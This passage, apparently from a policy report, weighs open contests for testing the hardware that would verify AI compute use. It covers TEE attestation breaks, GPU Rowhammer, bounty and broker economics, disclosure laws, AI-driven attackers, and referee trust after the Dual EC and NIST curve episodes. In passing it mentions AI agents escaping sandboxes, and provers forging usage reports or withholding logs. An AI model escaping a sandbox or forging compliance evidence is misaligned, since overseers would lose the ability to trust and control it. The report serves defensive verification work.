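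Mior is especially relevant to a contest because it breaks a protection that AMD claims to provide. Under SEV-SNP's published threat model, customers should not trust the start-up software, so the researchers stayed within AMD's own rules. Overlapping teams also found RMPocalypse in October 2025, which makes three separate attacks on the same start-up process in just over a year. This suggests that flaws cluster and that an organiser should reopen a contest after every major repair.

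Attestation can also fail in the protocol that connects two machines, even when both machines are sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A customer could check a genuine server but then send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. The group that writes the standard is now adding *formal verification*, in which software checks a mathematical model of a protocol against every attack the model allows. Entrants in a verification contest could do the same with only a specification and a computer.

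Chip makers rely on the people who write software for the TEE to prevent some side-channel leaks. When researchers showed that a cloud company could infer sensitive data from virtual machines protected by TDX, Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers could prevent the leak by following its guidance. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* describes another set of leaks as outside SEV-SNP's scope and gives similar advice. In AI compute verification, much of what leaks would be harmless, because the prover would only learn about its own models. But a leak from the monitoring program could reveal a signing key. Competitions should let attackers test that program along with the chip, because its programmers have to follow the guidance perfectly.

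### Bit flips on graphics cards

*Rowhammer* is an attack in which a program repeatedly accesses parts of a memory chip until nearby bits change value. Researchers first demonstrated it on ordinary computer memory in 2014 and have since turned to graphics cards. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that a University of Toronto team cut an AI model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent by flipping a single bit. The team attacked Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card, and Nvidia advised owners to turn on error correction.

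In April 2026, two teams working independently took control of a computer's main memory through its graphics card, according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026). One team induced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an RTX 6000. Both attacks required a memory protection to be off, which is the default, but a third attack, on the RTX A6000, worked even with it on.

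None of these cards is an H100, which uses a different type of memory, so the results don't show that data centre chips are vulnerable. An owner would also gain little from taking over a machine it already controls. The more plausible danger is that a customer renting part of a cluster could alter the records and make an honest owner look guilty. Contests usually test whether a cheater can escape detection, so few would test whether someone can frame an honest owner.

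### Why makers exclude physical attacks

After WireTap, Intel explained that its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data, so it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It advised customers to keep servers in secure buildings. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the later attack did not change its position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also called TEE.fail out of scope and said it planned no fixes. AMD gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to a team that included researchers at KU Leuven.

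This position is defensible for a company that sells processors to cloud companies, since stronger memory protection would slow every server and large cloud companies already guard their buildings. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at a blockchain company that uses TEEs, quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google. Glaze thinks designers were wrong to try to remove all need to trust the cloud company. Glaze sees the real benefit as making it too difficult for anyone to force the company to hand over customers' data, and thinks a company that depends on its customers' trust has little reason to steal that data itself.

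In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) accepts that the attacks need physical access but objects that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they broke the guarantees of several blockchain systems that let strangers run the servers and relied on TEEs to stop those strangers from cheating. Those systems resemble AI compute verification more closely than a bank's cloud contract does.

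Chip makers sometimes fix vulnerabilities that their scope statements exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that required physical access and fell outside the SEV-SNP threat model. AMD still released fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. The scope statement seems mainly to limit what AMD promises, and the company may still fix an excluded vulnerability when it can do so at a reasonable cost.

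Verifiers cannot adopt the same limit. As the engineer points out, attestation identifies the software on a machine but not who has physical control of it. Intel has proposed a partial remedy, the *Platform Ownership Endorsement*, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. A customer who trusts Google could use this to check that a server belongs to Google. In AI compute verification, however, the operator is the prover, the party under inspection, so its signature would only confirm that the prover controls the machine. A verifier would need an endorsement from its own guards or a neutral custodian, backed by seals that inspectors have shown they can check.

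### Who found the failures

Academics found most of these failures, often together with researchers at Google, and none of the attacks since autumn 2025 came from an open competition. That partly reflects who publishes, since intelligence agencies keep their attacks secret and chipmakers fix many flaws in private. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, though a successful attacker would have tried to avoid leaving evidence.

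Advocates of open competition can cite these attacks as evidence of how much outsiders can do with cheap equipment and no internal documents. A contest before deployment could have had the same people test the same designs while the makers could still change the hardware. But TEE.fail did not count as a break under the makers' own security claims. A referee using Intel's threat model would have had to reject it, and could then have announced that TDX had survived the contest.

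Timing attacks on AES software appeared four years after the AES standard, and SGX had been on sale for about ten years before anyone published a cheap way to extract its keys through the memory connection. A three-year contest could easily have closed before either discovery. But the delay depended partly on how hard people were looking. Once the KU Leuven, Georgia Tech and Purdue teams took up the problem, they produced three attacks in two months. A contest can draw researchers to a problem in this way, though it can't determine which attacks they find.

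A Google review of TDX version 1.5 supports the case for appointed testers. It concentrated on the trusted software at the centre of the system and found several new vulnerabilities. Testers with access to the makers' engineers would also have needed no hint about the memory, because Intel and AMD had already said in their own documents that they did not fully protect against physical attackers. The price of an attack was still unknown, but an appointed team could have measured it years earlier if a client had asked.

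The choice of target may matter more than the choice of testers. If a verifier wrote its own rules and counted every forged attestation as a break, WireTap, TEE.fail, DDRop, Fabricked and Mior would all qualify, regardless of what Intel and AMD consider in scope.

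## Whether capable attackers would take part and report

Even with such rules, a verifier could still learn little if the best attackers stayed away, or entered but withheld their best attacks. A contest needs entrants as skilled as the people a cheating state would employ. People that skilled can often sell their work elsewhere, and some live under governments that restrict what they may disclose.

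### What a flaw is worth to its finder

Makers of chips that support attestation offer fairly small rewards. Intel's *Bug Bounty Program* pays between $500 and $100,000 for a flaw, and AMD pays at most $30,000. An attack outside the maker's threat model, such as TEE.fail, may earn nothing. Apple's top award is $2 million, or more than $5 million with bonuses, but few people get close to that. Apple has paid $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, or roughly $44,000 each on average. Sophos, a security company, has paid $599,695 for 1,343 flaws in its own products since late 2017, or about $450 per flaw, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*.

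Brokers offer more because they want the flaw kept secret. They don't tell the maker about it, as ForkLog explains, so it keeps working for whoever buys it. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares the early 2026 prices of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, with prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into fully updated products for cash. TrendAI's parent company runs Pwn2Own and so has a stake in the comparison, but Crowdfense publishes its own price list.

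| What the flaws give access to | Pwn2Own prize, 2023–24 | Crowdfense's price |
|---|---|---|
| A phone | $150,000–250,000 | $5–7 million |
| A host computer, from inside a virtual machine | $150,000–250,000 | $500,000 |
| Full control of a Windows computer, for someone already using it | $30,000–90,000 | $100,000 |
| A home router | $3,000–25,000 | $50,000 |

The gap is widest for phones, which spy agencies most want to hack. According to Red Hot Cyber, Crowdfense's top advertised price for a phone exploit has risen from $3 million in 2018 to $7 million, partly because phones have become harder to break into. Sellers may get less.

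None of the price lists that TrendAI compiled includes an attestation key or a TEE. Somebody who can forge a chip's attestation today may have no obvious buyer, so a modest bounty might be enough to get a report. That would change if a treaty or the Chip Security Act made forged attestations valuable. An organiser would therefore get more for its money by running the competition before the system is in use.

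In any case, an organiser doesn't have to outbid every broker, because one honest finder is enough. If *N* people find the same flaw independently, and each has a chance *s* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*

Suppose only one finder in five would report a flaw (*s* = 20 per cent). The organiser then has an 89 per cent chance of hearing about it if there are ten finders, but a 36 per cent chance if there are two. Flaws in the enclosure would have fewer finders than flaws in the protocol, because far fewer people can open a modern chip package and leave it working than can attack software such as a web browser. The reward therefore matters more for the enclosure. With two finders, raising *s* to 40 per cent would increase the organiser's chance of hearing about the flaw to 64 per cent.

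For academics, the main reward is a publication. NIST had no money for attackers during the AES competition and relied on their wish to publish, and university teams produced most of the recent attacks on TEEs without a prize. A contest can rely on the same motive and spend little on prizes, but only if it promises entrants the right to publish by a fixed date, because a university can't easily let a doctoral student spend two years on work that the sponsor may suppress. Academics get little credit for dull but useful work, such as repeating a known attack on another product or documenting a failure, so prize money would do more good there.

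No prize will attract people who work secretly for an intelligence agency, but some specialists with links to a state compete in public. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists an entrant from Viettel, a telecoms company owned by Vietnam's defence ministry. The contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws over three days, according to securitypointbreak (2026).

### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

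Vercel (2026), a cloud company, offered up to $1 million in August 2026 to people who could break out of its *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. AI agents produce a lot of such code. The challenge lasted two weeks, and anyone eligible could attack the live service. Vercel paid only for attacks that entrants showed to work, not for flaws they had only found in the code.

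Any entrant could expect to earn less than the advertised $1 million. A single report could earn at most $50,000, for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Similarly, Microsoft's contest the year before advertised up to $4 million but paid $1.6 million, on more than 600 submissions, according to Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025).

Vercel's challenge turned up a serious flaw. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo, of the security firm pwn.ai, found a way for code in a sandbox to read memory on the computer hosting it. On his own machines, he also took control of the host. The flaw was in a layer of the Linux kernel that almost every large cloud company uses to keep its customers apart. The kernel's maintainers rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and a Red Hat engineer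 wrote the fix. Vercel said that no entrant had shown access to a customer's files or secrets, and nobody has reported a real attack.

*Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Yibelo received the full $50,000, although Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) attributes that figure to another news site. Crowdfense offers ten times as much for an escape from comparable VMware or Microsoft products. Yibelo's firm also got a good deal of publicity, which must have had some value. The case shows that an able attacker may report a valuable flaw for a tenth of what a broker might pay. It is weak evidence of how common this is, because people who sell their findings don't announce it.

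The challenge also contradicted some reassuring results. Before it began, Vercel's chief technology officer had an AI model without safeguards try to escape the sandbox, and it failed. Antipov describes a separate experiment in September in which an AI agent escaped from similar systems but not from Firecracker, which Vercel uses for its sandboxes. A month later, Vercel confirmed Yibelo's attack. Yibelo also used an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but his team directed the investigation and checked the results.

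### National rules on who may report to whom

Chinese researchers were among the strongest entrants at Pwn2Own until their government stopped them from going. In 2017, Chinese teams took the top three places and the contest paid out $833,000. In 2018, no Chinese teams attended, and the organisers said that some countries no longer allowed participation. The contest paid out $267,000 that year. Contests also differ from year to year in other ways, but the two-thirds fall in payouts suggests that losing one country's attackers can greatly weaken a contest.

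That November a new contest, the Tianfu Cup, opened in Chengdu, offering prizes of up to $1 million. The top prize awarded, $200,000, went to a researcher who had broken into an iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws two months later. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* reported that, according to US intelligence, Chinese authorities had used the attack against Uyghurs before the fix. If so, the contest gave a government a working attack, and the organiser of a verification contest would need to convince entrants from every country that it won't do the same.

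Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within two days of learning of it. Researchers may report a flaw to the product's maker, even a foreign one, but may not give unpublished details to any other foreign organisation or person, and they generally have to wait for a fix before publishing. A few months after the rules took effect, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, after one of the company's engineers reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, to the American foundation that maintains it and the company did not promptly tell the ministry.

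These rules would prevent a Chinese engineer from sending a break to a foreign organiser unless the organiser had also made the product. The engineer could report to the maker, but everyone else would depend on the maker to share the report. The rules appear to cover products, so a Chinese cryptographer could probably still publish a flaw in a protocol that exists only on paper. This is another reason to hold the first contest on specifications. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how flaws reported to the ministry could reach bodies that work with China's intelligence service. According to TrendAI, most of the Chinese buying programmes that once published their terms have gone out of public view, so the country's market for flaws has also become harder to observe.

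The United States does not require private researchers to report flaws to the government, but its agencies may keep secret the flaws they find themselves. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, a board from intelligence, defence and civilian departments weighs a flaw's intelligence value against the risk to everyone who uses the product. The NSA provides the secretariat, and the board includes the Commerce Department, which is the verifier under the Chip Security Act. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, but the government did not say how many they kept secret.

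The charter exempts flaws that security researchers intend to disclose quickly, which should protect a contest's entries. But a president can change this policy, which also allows agreements with private companies or foreign partners to restrict disclosure. If the NSA found a way to forge a rival's usage reports, the board would have to decide whether to tell American inspectors about it while American spies were using it. China's agencies would face a similar choice. A verifier should not expect either government to enter its best attacks, and can only hope that independent researchers find the same ones.

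### Sending test hardware abroad

Export controls would restrict a contest on AI accelerators but perhaps not one on enclosures. An American organiser would need a licence to send H100s to a team in China. The organiser could also need one to show unpublished chip designs to a foreign engineer, even in the United States, because US law can treat this as an export to the engineer's country. Published designs are mostly outside the controls, which gives an open contest an advantage over a red team that works from confidential documents.

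The enclosures in the trial described earlier would contain a heater instead of an AI chip, which avoids the strictest export controls. Each would still hold a processor that uses encryption, which falls under lighter but not trivial rules. A larger obstacle is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive most American technology. It includes several Chinese universities and Qihoo 360, the security company whose team won Pwn2Own in 2017. An organiser could avoid some of these problems by making the units in a third country, without American parts or technology.

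Laws on hacking tools can also affect entries. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 countries, added software for breaking into computers to its list. HP, which then ran Pwn2Own, pulled out of the 2015 contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how Japan's version of the rules applied to attacks that crossed the border. In 2017 the members exempted information exchanged to report and fix flaws. An organiser would still need legal advice in each entrant's country before announcing the contest.

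### When to publish a break in equipment already in use

Security researchers have mostly settled on *coordinated disclosure*. Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, the maker prepares a fix, and the finder publishes once the fix is available or an agreed deadline has passed. Makers used to ignore private reports for months or years, and a deadline, such as the 90 days Pwn2Own allows, gives them a reason to hurry. The arrangement works well when customers can install an update, but a flaw in a chip's circuits may not be fixable within 90 days, or at all.

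Courts have disagreed about whether companies can stop researchers from publishing security flaws. In 2008 the chipmaker NXP asked a Dutch court to stop Radboud University from publishing weaknesses in the MIFARE Classic, a chip used in transport passes and door cards around the world. The court refused, reasoning that any damage came from the sale of a flawed chip and not from the article about it. In 2013, at Volkswagen's request, an English court blocked a paper about a chip used in car immobilisers, even though the researchers had warned the chip's maker months earlier. They published the paper two years later with one sentence removed.

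Those who favour publication argue that keeping a flaw secret protects people only until someone else finds it. Estimates of how often that happens vary widely. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of attacks in 2017 and found that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of the flaws behind them in a year. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly rate at 15 to 20 per cent for a large set of flaws in browsers and other common software. Over five years, outsiders would find 25 per cent of secret flaws at the RAND rate and 56 per cent at 15 per cent a year. Neither study covers hardware, where finding a flaw takes more equipment and rediscovery is probably slower.

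Publishing a break also lets owners guard affected machines more closely and keeps other designers from repeating the mistake. Most importantly, it alerts verifiers, who would otherwise go on trusting forged reports.

The case against publication is unusually strong for AI compute verification. If researchers publish a way to forge a usage report, every prover learns it at once, already has the hardware, and may be able to use the attack until someone replaces the chips. A bank, by contrast, can replace a card when researchers publish a flaw in it. Publication might most help a prover that could not have found the attack itself. The public may also have no use for the details.

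Much of this conflict goes away if the finder discloses the break separately from the method. The verifier needs to know quickly which evidence has become unreliable, and since when, so that it can send inspectors and recheck old reports. It can do both without the method being public. A contest could announce within days that a named version of a chip can no longer support a given claim, and withhold the method for a period fixed in the rules, perhaps a year for a protocol and longer for circuits. Designers of rival systems could read the method earlier, in confidence.

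This compromise has a weakness, since attackers can learn from the announcement where to look. Vercel's announcement was a poor clue because, as Firerun reported, Vercel's chief executive confirmed a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, on 3 October, but the details that came out by the middle of the month placed it in the kernel's networking code. The organizers of a verification contest would have to say accurately which chip and which claim had failed, and might then withhold the method for a year. A capable team with an AI model could well find the same flaw in that time.

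The usual practice of telling the maker first also works badly between rival states. If the maker is in one of them, that state learns of the flaw first. Under China's 2021 rules, a Chinese maker would have to tell the government within two days. Both sides would probably insist on receiving the report at the same time.

### What AI attackers change

AI has made expert effort much cheaper, as the attack on HAWK showed, so an organiser no longer has to rely on volunteers taking an interest in every candidate. Spending $100,000 on AI attacks against each of 15 protocols would cost $1.5 million, not much more than the prizes at the Berlin contest. Each protocol would get the same scrutiny, which volunteers never provide, and the organiser could repeat the attacks whenever a stronger model came out. AI helps less with enclosures, because although a model can read firmware and analyse power measurements,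 a person with tools still has to open the enclosure.

If many teams use the same model, they may miss the same flaws, so a hundred failed attempts would be less reassuring than a hundred independent ones. But when one team finds a flaw, another will probably find it soon, which should make keeping it secret for sale to a broker less valuable and reporting it more attractive.

When reports take little effort to produce, many are invalid. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products after invalid AI-generated ones overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). GitHub had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Even over the longer history of Sophos's programme, only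 19 per cent of submissions earned a reward. Vercel's demand for a live demonstration is a good filter. Apple has a neater one. It plants "flags" in its systems that an attacker can capture to prove how far the attack got. The standing target for attestation suggested earlier, a signature on a false statement, would provide the same kind of proof for a chip.

Access to the best hacking tools has become unequal, however. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their own software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose first partners included Nvidia. If a contest on Nvidia's attestation had been running that month, Nvidia could have searched for flaws with a tool that the public attackers lacked. It could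 then have improved security by repairing what it found, but the public attackers' failure would have been weaker evidence that the chips were secure.

The size of the reduction would depend on whether the model was mainly better at finding flaws or at exploiting them. Exploitation matters a great deal in a contest that demands working attacks, because an entrant who finds a weakness but can't use it to forge a report wins nothing.

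Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, so outsiders waited only about two months. But its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, and a contestant's questions about how to forge an attestation look much like a criminal's. Organisers would have to arrange exemptions for entrants. AI companies might agree for a known university team, less readily for an anonymous team, and probably not for a Chinese team, since Anthropic does not offer its models in China. A Chinese state team would still have whatever models its government could build or steal.

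AI companies are trying to involve more outsiders in testing their systems. In September a startup used Claude to reach an internal OpenAI code repository and earned $6,500, according to Waqas (2026), in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that by November OpenAI had raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 and planned a security sprint with outside researchers.

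The strongest AI attackers may be unreleased models, and the companies that hold them would be among the first provers under any agreement to limit training. A company that found a way to forge its own usage reports would have a reason to keep quiet, though it would also want to know whether its competitors could do the same. An organiser could ask these companies to run their best internal models against every candidate and hand over complete logs, including those of failed attempts, but it could not easily confirm that the logs were complete.

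## Who could referee credibly

Even if entrants hand over their best attacks, a referee has to judge those attacks. The referee sets the rules, supplies the samples, decides disputed breaks, publishes the reasons for its decisions and controls any later change to the winning design. A rival state will look for bias in each of these tasks.

A referee who reports that a design was broken can publish a demonstration for sceptics to check, such as a valid signature on a false statement. If the referee reports that nobody broke it, there is no such demonstration, so outsiders have to trust that the samples were genuine, that the referee did not dismiss a valid attack, and that the product now on sale is the one that competitors attacked. NIST earned that kind of trust with the AES competition, but lost much of it over standards that it wrote without a competition.

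### Dual EC and the objections NIST overruled

Dual EC DRBG is a method of generating the random numbers from which systems make their keys. An attacker who can predict those numbers doesn't need to break the cipher. The NSA supplied the method along with two public constants, and whoever picks the constants can choose them so that they can predict the output. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), a talk by a NIST cryptographer, notes that whoever picks the constants can also do so in a way that proves they have no such backdoor, but NIST did not ask the NSA for that proof.

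While the standard was being prepared, researchers pointed out in 2005 that the constants might hide a backdoor, and showed in 2006 that the output was slightly biased, which violated NIST's own requirements. Discarding more of the output would have fixed the bias and, as people later realised, made the backdoor impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. NIST let users generate their own constants, but it recommended the NSA's and required them for validation. According to Kelsey, nobody seems ever to have generated their own. More than 50 validated products included the random number generator.

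In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested that the NSA had planted a backdoor in the method. NIST told people within days to stop using it, and later asked an outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review how NIST wrote standards. The committee recruited seven experts, whose individual reports appear in its *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One of them, Edward Felten of Princeton University, thought it highly likely that the NSA had a backdoor and that NIST had sincerely believed there was none. NIST had no specialists at the time in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind the method, so it deferred to the NSA, which did.

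A NIST employee told the panel that the agency had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to standardise anything that could contain one. The second question is much easier to answer, and a verification contest could base an entry rule on it. The rule would exclude any design whose maker could have kept a copy of a key or chosen a constant to its own advantage, even if everyone trusted the maker.

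The review itself was limited, because the NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the panel could see it, and Felten wrote his report while some documents were still under legal review. He also examined a 1989 agreement that let either agency take a dispute over a security standard to cabinet secretaries and possibly the president, with no action allowed until the dispute was settled. He considered this inappropriate if it amounted to a veto for the NSA. The agreement was in force throughout the AES competition, since the agencies didn't replace it until 2010. There is no sign that the NSA used it during the competition, but a foreign entrant could reasonably have asked whether it had.

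Ronald Rivest, another panel member quoted by Threatpost, thought the harm to users might be small but the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable. The advisory board's remedies included hiring more cryptographers and holding open competitions "where appropriate". Dual EC therefore supports the case for competitions but weakens the case for NIST as a referee. NIST has since promised to name NSA staff as co-authors, answer every public comment in public and require public analysis of any algorithm the NSA contributes. Kelsey, who described these changes, said they were mostly not enough without a change of culture and more independent expertise.

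The expertise to referee would be harder to build for AI chips than for ciphers. NIST can check an attack on a cipher with a few mathematicians and a computer. It would need a laboratory to judge a disputed attack on a sealed enclosure, along with people who open chips for a living, many of whom work for chipmakers or intelligence agencies.

### Where the curve seeds came from

NIST's competitions were for algorithms, so it had no physical samples to supply. The closest parallel in its record is a set of 15 elliptic curves for digital signatures, which it published and recommended in 2000. The NSA generated all 15. Two of these curves, P-256 and P-384, now secure much of the web, and Nvidia's attestation keys use P-384.

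Each disputed curve comes from running a starting number, or *seed*, through a hash function. The hash prevents anyone from picking a particular curve directly, but they could still try seeds until they got a curve with a weakness that only they knew about. Felten pointed out that if one curve in a million had such a weakness, the NSA would have needed about a million tries. NIST could not tell his panel how many seeds the NSA had tried. In 2019, NIST said in reply to a public-records request that it had no relevant documents (quoted in Weis, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*).

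The best available explanation was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. He died in 2023, and later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the missing seeds. In October 2026 a team at Anthropic, using its Claude model, claimed the bounty. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998.

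Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program and worked out how much freedom the NSA would have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had

63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰

choices. A method of rigging the curves that Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017 relied on about 2⁷⁰, a trillion times as many. The answer rules out that method and makes a backdoor much less plausible in general.

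It doesn't quite rule out a hidden weakness, because a billion tries would be enough to find one that affects one curve in a million, as in Felten's example. Every public researcher would have had to miss such a common weakness for over 25 years, which seems unlikely. But that argument is less reassuring until Anthropic and OpenAI say which systems are affected by the undisclosed weaknesses they announced on 5 December. The generator also produced about twice as many usable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda suspects something mundane, such as a bug, and now recommends the NIST curves over their best-known rival.

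The NSA was probably innocent here, but it took 26 years to find that out because nobody had kept a record. In 2014, Felten had suggested fixing the problem by drawing new seeds at random in a public ceremony. The organiser of a hardware contest could have sample chips chosen the same way, because if the maker picks them, people will wonder whether it picked good ones. Each side could draw serial numbers at random from units on their way to ordinary customers, with the other side watching, and publish the list.

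### The change to SHA-3 after the result

In 2013 NIST was criticised for planning to standardise Keccak, the winner of its SHA-3 competition, with smaller capacities than its designers had submitted. The critics would probably have accepted the same change a year earlier. Keccak works on a block of 1,600 bits. Part of the block takes in the message, and the rest, called the *capacity*, has no direct contact with it. A larger capacity makes the function more secure but slower, because it leaves less room for the message. The last column shows, for each setting, how hard it would be to find an input that matches a given fingerprint.

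| Function | Capacity as submitted | Capacity in the 2013 plan | Strength as submitted and as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA3-224 | 448 bits | 256 bits | 224 bits, then 128 |
| SHA3-256 | 512 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits, then 128 |
| SHA3-384 | 768 bits | 512 bits | 384 bits, then 256 |
| SHA3-512 | 1,024 bits | 512 bits | 512 bits, then 256 |

With the smaller capacity, SHA3-512 would have taken in 1,088 bits of message at each step instead of 576, or 89 per cent more. Collision resistance, which matters most for signatures, would not have changed. Even 128 bits, the lowest figure in the table, requires more work than any computer could do.

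The idea came partly from Keccak's own designers. The Keccak team's *Yes, this is Keccak!* (2013) explains that they had discussed it with NIST in February, and that NIST presented it publicly that month and several times afterwards. But the argument peaked at the end of September, a few weeks after the first reports about Dual EC. In *Will Keccak = SHA-3?*, Schneier (2013) argued that NIST had to standardise Keccak as selected because there was so much mistrust. He at first wrongly described the plan as an internal change to the algorithm, and later corrected himself. Nicholas Weaver, a commenter on his post, thought people trusted AES partly because NIST had adopted the winner unmodified.

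The Keccak designers gave way first, in *A concrete proposal* (2013), where they called NIST's plan technically fine but suggested larger capacities "to improve public acceptance". On 1 November NIST emailed the people following the process, and Heimes (2013) reported in *The new SHA-3 is the old SHA-3* that NIST was dropping the plan. The final standard kept the original capacities and added two new functions for users who want the faster settings.

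Giving in had a downside. Bernstein calls the 512-bit strength useless, and says it makes SHA-3 considerably slower than necessary and has held back its adoption. But it is hard to see what else NIST could have done by October 2013, because people no longer believed its assurances.

In its rules, NIST had asked for adjustable designs but had not said who would choose the final settings, or when. The organizers of a verification contest would need to decide this in advance, since hardware changes far more often than a hash function. Raspberry Pi, for example, revised its chip within a year. The simplest rule would be to give attackers a fixed period to test any change made after the result, including new firmware, before a verifier relies on it. Urgent repairs would need an exception, and the parties should agree beforehand who can declare one.

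### National institutes and chipmakers

NIST would have a conflict of interest over AI chips that it didn't have over AES. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which would enforce the Chip Security Act. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominates. The tests may have been sound, but Chinese readers had little reason to think so after Lutnick presented them that way.

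On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator announced that it had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. It asked the company for an explanation and documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial, in which he argued that kill switches would help hackers and cited the Clipper Chip as a warning.

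The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and it may have had commercial or diplomatic motives, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But Nvidia could not settle the matter with a denial, because a company with a backdoor in its chips would also deny it. An American institute would have the same difficulty if it vouched for a location check on Nvidia's chips, as would China's regulator if it tried to convince Washington about a check on Huawei's.

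A chipmaker can still run a useful contest. Raspberry Pi announced weaknesses in its own product and paid four winners, although its rules promised only one prize. Few people will suspect a maker of inventing flaws in its own chips, but they have more reason to doubt a maker that reports finding none. A maker is therefore better suited to supplying samples and documents than to judging the result.

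Britain tried something in between. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its telecoms equipment, and from 2014 a board led by British intelligence officials oversaw the work. The centre had access to Huawei's source code, far more than any contestant would get. It found serious defects, which the officials attributed to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. In 2018 and 2019 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had read matched the code in the equipment. Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, mainly because new American sanctions would force the company to change its suppliers. The centre's findings seem to have been widely believed, perhaps because they reflected badly on Huawei, which had paid for them.

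### Academics and international bodies

In the CAESAR cipher competition, a committee of about 18 cryptographers, most of them academics, chose the winners without a government referee. Bernstein was its non-voting secretary, and a NIST grant covered some of the costs. Entrants had to accept in advance that the committee's decisions were collective expert judgements and could not be appealed. Entrants who disagreed with a published attack were expected to respond promptly and in public, without waiting for the committee to rule.

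The CAESAR cryptography competition handled disputed breaks fairly well. The official list, *CAESAR submissions* on the Cryptographic competitions site, marks nine first-round designs as withdrawn. Most of their designers withdrew them after someone published an attack, so the committee did not have to rule on those designs. The final portfolio contains six designs in three categories of use, two of which have a first and second choice.

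The committee's weak point was that it included entrants. Hongjun Wu, Bart Preneel and Phillip Rogaway were all members, and each worked on designs that reached the final portfolio. Nobody seems to have shown that this affected the result, and in a small field it is hard to find experts who haven't entered. Two governments would be less willing to accept this overlap, especially if a committee member's laboratory depended on one of them for funding. An academic committee also has no authority to obtain chips from a factory or send inspectors into a data centre.

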